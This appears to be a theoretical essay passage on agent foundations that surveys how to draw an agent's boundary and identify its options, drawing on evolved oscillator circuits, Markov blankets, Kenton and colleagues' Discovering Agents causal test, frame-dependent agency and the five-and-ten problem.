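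A computer program then imitated natural selection. It tried many switch settings on the real board, scored each one, and combined and altered the best to produce the next generation. The score rewarded steady output near the target frequency. It also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, because earlier attempts had shown that transistors were very unlikely to start oscillating by chance. In 10 of the 20 runs, the program found a circuit that oscillated within 1% of the target.

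Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. When Bird and Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, they found weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. The circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, with the metal tracks printed on the board acting as an aerial. These waves were steady enough to earn a good score during each two-millisecond test. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close to the board.

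Other circuits relied on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell also simulated the oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

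The search program's only options were switch settings. In Cartesian frame terms, the designers had listed the rows correctly but left out columns, such as whether nearby computers were on, so they were wrong about what some settings would do. A finite list of commands therefore doesn't limit a system to the effects its designers have in mind. The program found the unexpected effects because it tested each setting on a real board instead of in a simulation.

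Layzell had drawn the circuit's boundary to exclude the oscilloscope, which he treated as an instrument, but the circuit that worked included it. The experiment is limited evidence about agents, because the circuits had no beliefs and made no choices, and the radio waves were an input. But the warehouse robot's designers could make the same kind of mistake about an output. If they trained the robot by trial and error on real crates, it might learn to use the heat or vibration of its casing, although neither is on its list of commands.

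### Whether any boundary is the right one

All of these models take a boundary as given and work out what follows from it. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of small simulated agents, uses "agent" for a set of components that the researchers picked in advance, and argues that a deeper theory would need a way to determine which components make up the agent. It suggests that an agent might be a physical system that maintains its own stable causal borders. Other researchers have tried to find the boundary in data or in a system's dynamics.

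Another answer is that no boundary is the right one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries and that choosing one is arbitrary. It adds that calling a system an agent requires three other arbitrary choices: what counts as the system causing its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to an observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of the system.

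Even if a robot's options depend on where the boundary is drawn, some facts about them are objective. Once someone has put the arm outside the robot, it is a fact that the robot can't ensure that the crate moves. Some plausible boundaries are also better than others for making a decision. Suppose a robot's lift motor probably works, but would start a fire if it had seized and the robot sent the lift command. If the motor is inside the boundary, the best option is "send the command with a working motor", which ignores the risk of fire. Putting the motor outside makes that risk count, so the robot should send no command. The motor belongs outside because the robot can't repair it by deliberating.

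That test is less helpful for the two robots that run the same program, because causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether the first robot's deliberation determines what the second does. Even if no boundary is right, the first robot has to decide whether to move the crate. Drawing the boundary around one robot favours defecting, while drawing it around both favours cooperating.

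## Finding actions in a physical system from outside

A modeller who draws a boundary by hand could always have drawn a different one. To avoid making that choice, an observer might start from a complete description of how a system changes over time and look for actions in it. In the warehouse example, the observer would know every physical rule, but nobody would have labelled any part of the building as a robot or a command.

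Mathematicians call such a description a dynamical system. It has a configuration space, which contains every arrangement the system could be in, and a rule that leads from each arrangement to the next. A decision could select the region that the system's path enters next, change the rule, or be part of the starting point.

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its state is its position and one bit of memory. Each second, it moves one step right if the bit is 1 and left if the bit is 0. It starts at position 0 with the bit at 1, so after three seconds it is at position 3. An observer wants to describe turning back at that point as one of the robot's options.

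The rule permits the robot to move only from position 3 to 4, so saying that it could move to either 2 or 4 adds a choice that the physics doesn't contain. Changing the rule would let the robot turn back, but every decision would then alter a law of nature. Changing the starting bit would leave the rule alone, but the robot would then have moved left from the beginning and never reached position 3.

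The observer can repair this last approach by giving the robot a second bit, which stores the decision from the start but has no effect until position 3, where it determines the robot's direction. Two starting points that differ only in this bit lead to the same positions for three seconds and different positions afterwards. No law has to change, and the observer can look for pairs of possible histories that match outside the robot and then diverge. But only one history happens, so the observer also has to decide which others were possible.

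### Patterns that could have continued differently

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, base a definition of action on such pairs. They work with Markov chains, systems that change in steps and whose present state fixes the probabilities of the next. Nothing inside a Markov chain can make anything happen beyond what those probabilities allow, so they ask why people call some events actions, rather than looking for events that an agent adds to the world. Nobody calls a sunrise an action, because its causes are well understood, whereas the workings of an animal's brain are hidden or too complicated to follow. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, adds the example of lightning, which people attributed to Zeus before they could explain it.

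What acts, on this definition, is a pattern, meaning the values of certain variables at certain times. Patterns suit things that move. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, a shape called a glider travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Someone first has to decide which patterns count as entities. Suppose an entity in history $x$ occupies the variables $A_t$ at time $t$, and $V_t$ contains all the variables at that time. The entity acts at $t$ if another possible history $y$ contains an entity, occupying $B_t$, such that

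$$B_t=A_t,\qquad x_{V_t\setminus A_t}=y_{V_t\setminus A_t},\qquad x_{A_{t+1}}\neq y_{B_{t+1}}$$

At time $t$, the two entities occupy the same place and have exactly the same surroundings, but they differ one step later. One therefore cannot predict from the surroundings at time $t$ which continuation will follow.

Biehl tests the definition on a system of two cells, each of which is 0 or 1 and keeps its value for three steps. The four possible histories are equally likely.

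| History | Upper cell | Lower cell | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |

He counts a pattern as an entity if its probability is higher than it would be if its parts were independent, however one divides it into parts. "The upper cell is 0 at the first two steps" is an entity. It has a probability of 1/2, as does each of its two parts, so its probability would be only 1/4 if they were independent. "Both cells are 0 at the first step" isn't an entity, because its probability is 1/4, the same as if its parts were independent.

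In histories A and C, the lower cell is 0 at the first step, so the upper cell has the same surroundings in both. At the second step, the upper cell is 0 in A and 1 in C. By the definition, the upper cell in A therefore acts at the first step, and its action is being 0 at the second. Yet it never changes and has no effect on the lower cell. A rock could likewise act by staying warm, if it counted as an entity and could have been cold in the same surroundings.

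Biehl calls the definition "deliberately weak". An action doesn't have to serve a purpose, affect the surroundings or result from the entity's earlier state. He wants the choice of entities to exclude unsuitable cases, especially random events, which are unpredictable but which nobody would call actions.

A noisy version of the same system shows that this choice doesn't always exclude them. At each step, both cells keep their values with probability 0.97, and the pair switches to each of the other three combinations with probability 0.01. Biehl finds two entities that are identical at the first step and have the same surroundings, but one continues in the lower cell and the other in the upper. They differ only because of noise, yet both count as acting. He considers requiring an entity's earlier state to influence its later one. But if the definition of action connects an entity's states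 over time, it is less clear why we need a separate definition of entities.

The definition can also exclude too much. Biehl and Polani apply it to the usual model of an agent, in which a memory $M$ interacts with an environment $E$, and find that actions occur exactly when

$$H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)>0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the next memory state remains once the environment's present state is known. For the upper cell it is 1 bit, because knowing the lower cell's value leaves both values of the upper cell equally likely. The upper cell therefore counts as acting, even though it never changes. Suppose that the warehouse robot's next state depends only on whether the crate in front of it is sturdy. Its next state can then be predicted from the crate, so the entropy is 0 and the robot doesn't count as acting, even though it responds perfectly to the crate. Biehl and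 Polani's test detects independence from the surroundings, but good deliberation often makes an agent more dependent on them.

### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston looks for the boundary itself in a system's statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables $b$ that separates some internal variables $\mu$ from the external ones $\eta$, in the sense that

$$P(\mu,\eta\mid b)=P(\mu\mid b)\,P(\eta\mid b)$$

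Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. The warehouse robot's camera signal might be a sensory state, and its motor signal an active state. The robot's options would then be the possible values of its active states.

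A system can have many blankets. Suppose the robot's memory determines the motor signal, the signal moves the arm, and the arm moves the crate, with some noise at each stage. If the observer knows the signal, the memory provides no further information about the arm or the crate, so the signal is a blanket. But if the observer knows the arm's position, neither the memory nor the signal provides further information about the crate, so the arm's position is a blanket too. The robot's options are commands if the observer chooses the signal as the blanket, and movements if the observer chooses the arm's position. Even perfect statistics would not settle whether "send the lift command" or "raise the arm" is the option.

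The main criticism, developed by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, is that this approach confuses a feature of a model with a feature of the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to identify which variables in a model one can ignore when predicting another. Adding or removing variables can move the blanket even though nothing physical has changed. The statistics alone would not be enough to establish a real boundary, even in cases a defender can point to, such as a living cell, where a blanket might coincide with the membrane. The evidence for a real boundary in that case is the membrane itself.

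Objects that move raise a further difficulty. According to Biehl, Friston's blankets, at least as originally formulated, identify a structure at one time but do not determine which structure at the next time is the same one. This matters when several similar structures collide or overlap. Biehl's patterns avoid the problem because they are defined across time.

### Changing what an action does

An observer who can experiment on a system has more evidence than one who can only watch it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy. The proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent's behaviour is "moved by reasons". A firm, for example, would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that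 is the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses to go left or right, $D$. Its new position, $X$, matches its choice with probability $p$, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility, $U$, is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is a simple chain:

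$$D\rightarrow X\rightarrow U$$

Each variable also has a mechanism, which specifies how that variable depends on the one before it. The mechanism for $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, the one for $U$ is the placing of the cheese, and the one for $D$ is the mouse's policy. Going right is worth $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, and going left is worth 1 minus that. A mouse that knows $p$ and $q$ and wants cheese should therefore choose as follows:

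| $p$ | $q$ | Value of right | Value of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |

The top row gives Kenton and colleagues' numbers. Moving the cheese or making the ice very slippery changes the mouse's policy, so the graph of mechanisms has arrows from both to the policy. The last row shows that a small change can leave the policy unchanged, so an observer who tried only small changes might miss an arrow.

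The observer also needs to find out what the mouse wants. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. The arrow from the placing of the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect in this way, because $U$ has no effects in the graph. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. $D$ is therefore a decision, $U$ is a utility, and $X$ is neither.

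The test requires demanding interventions. The observer has to change one mechanism while holding all the others fixed, then check whether the policy responds. The mouse must be able to discover the change, so the ice has to stay slippery over many rounds, and the observer has to wait until the mouse finishes learning. Tilting the floor once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, would not show whether it adapts. To identify terminal arrows, the observer must also cut variables off from their effects. An observer who knows the dynamics completely could do all this in a simulation, but the simulation would have to include the learning.

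The result depends on how much of a system's history the experiment covers. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI system that has finished training. If the warehouse robot's program can no longer learn and its designers swap the wires for lifting and reversing, the robot will keep making mistakes. Under the test, the decision would then belong to the process that produced the program, although the robot is the one comparing lifting with waiting.

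### One agent or two

zac_kenton (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, a blog post about the paper, applies the test to a learning system with two parts. A critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the actions are left and right, with rewards of 3 and 5. The critic learns these values, and the actor goes right. If the rewards change places and the critic learns the new values, the actor goes left. But if the observer swaps the rewards while holding the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right, because it responds only to the critic.

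The test therefore finds two decisions with different utilities. The critic's utility is higher the closer its estimate is to the actual reward, and the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action taken. Finding both matters because a graph that represented only the critic as an agent would suggest that the system wasn't trying to influence its reward, although the two parts together plainly are.

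In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey objects that the test starts with variables already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In a physical system, it isn't obvious what counts as a policy. He asks whether a spinal reflex does, and whether an ant that fights is acting on a representation of saving its queen. He doubts these questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that in a repeated game the division follows naturally from the ordinary variables, because the mechanisms are whatever stays the same within a round but can change between rounds. He suggests that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. His reply about repetition works for the mice-on-ice example but helps less with a choice that an agent faces only once.

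*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism, that the test can find an agent in a causal model whose mechanisms are written as separate variables but not in essentially the same model with the mechanisms left out. The test also assumes that some variable in the model represents the agent's utility. The paper instead uses ordinary causal models and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, measured by how accurately one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal. This suits borderline cases such as thermostats. The original test still has an advantage for identifying options, because it depends on what the system would do if its actions had different effects. Herrmann's desirability tracking involves a similar question from the agent's side.

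Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, identifies an agent by its program instead of by a boundary in space. Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesians use one, and they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable distribution in the set. In the physicalist version, their hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs, including their own. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs a world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if a different output from that program would have required the world's history to be different. An agent locates itself wherever a world runs its program, so the two warehouse robots with the same program and the same inputs make a single choice. This leaves the problem of determining which program the agent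 is. The agent must also consider outputs that its program may be logically unable to give, as in functional decision theory.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the observer includes, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, add the words "given a set of variables" to their summary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the more general claim that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. A frame combines four commitments: a boundary, and standards for what counts as causing actions, pursuing goals and adapting.

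The paper illustrates the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of how the person acts and observes, or just another object, depending on what the person is doing. For a learning program built on a neural network, a modeller could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and that choice can change even the optimal policy.

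*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* relies on Kenton and colleagues for the question of whether a system causes its own actions. Their test can find an agent when a system is described with one set of variables and none when it is described with another. A system's goals are no easier to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and any behaviour is optimal for a system that gets zero reward whatever it does. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what counts as adapting. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

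These examples show that a verdict about agency requires commitments. The paper also claims that these commitments are arbitrary, but the examples don't show that. It acknowledges that its argument is philosophical and lacks a formal proof, and it leaves open how to choose a frame. It discusses a rule of preferring the frames that best predict or explain a system's behaviour. This rule would exclude many frames, such as one in which a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

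Like agency, a train's speed depends on a frame, but physicists can calculate its speed in one frame from its speed in another. Frames for agency have no such general rule, although the morphisms between Cartesian frames allow some comparisons between boundaries. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that depending on a frame makes agency a matter of perspective. Answering this objection would require either a conversion rule or a way of selecting variables that doesn't depend on what interests the observer.

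Replying to a question about the test, zac_kenton expects that merging variables to simplify a model won't usually change whether it contains any agents, but has no proof of this. Merging can, however, change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. So two observers might agree that the warehouse contains an agent but disagree about whether its options are motor commands, arm movements or joint movements of both robots.

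### What the agent could learn from an observer

Suppose engineers apply the causal test to the warehouse robot and find that its motor command is a decision. They could tell the robot, which would then have experimental evidence for deliberating about commands rather than the crate's position. But the test identifies which variable is a decision, not which values it can take. The mouse has two options, neither of which is standing still, because Kenton and colleagues gave $D$ two values.

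The same experiments could still help the engineers correct a list. If the robot never reversed, however useful they made reversing, they would have a reason to remove that command. They could also discover options that nobody had listed. If they made a warm casing useful and the robot began to plan for longer, planning time would pass the test as a decision, but they would notice this only if they had thought to include planning time among the variables. The experiments would also show what the robot does after it has adapted, which may differ from what it can do now about the crate in front of it.

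Biehl and Polani's definition is less helpful in practice. Under this definition, the upper cell in history A acts because another possible history has a 1 in its place. But a cell that is already 0 could never have become 1. A deciding agent needs to know what would follow if it acted differently from its actual situation, and the agent in the other history may have had a different memory all along.

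Even if an outside observer correctly identifies an agent's options, the agent may not choose any better. The five-and-ten program takes the five when the bills have their usual values, because of its spurious proof about the ten. Suppose an observer rewrites the universe program so that taking the five yields 0. The program can now take the five only if it proves that the ten would yield less than 0, and no outcome on its list is that low. If its formal system proves nothing false, the search fails and the program takes the ten. Its choice has changed because the effects of its actions changed, so it passes the causal test. The observer can conclude that both bills are options for the program, but once the five is worth $5 again, the program will take it again.
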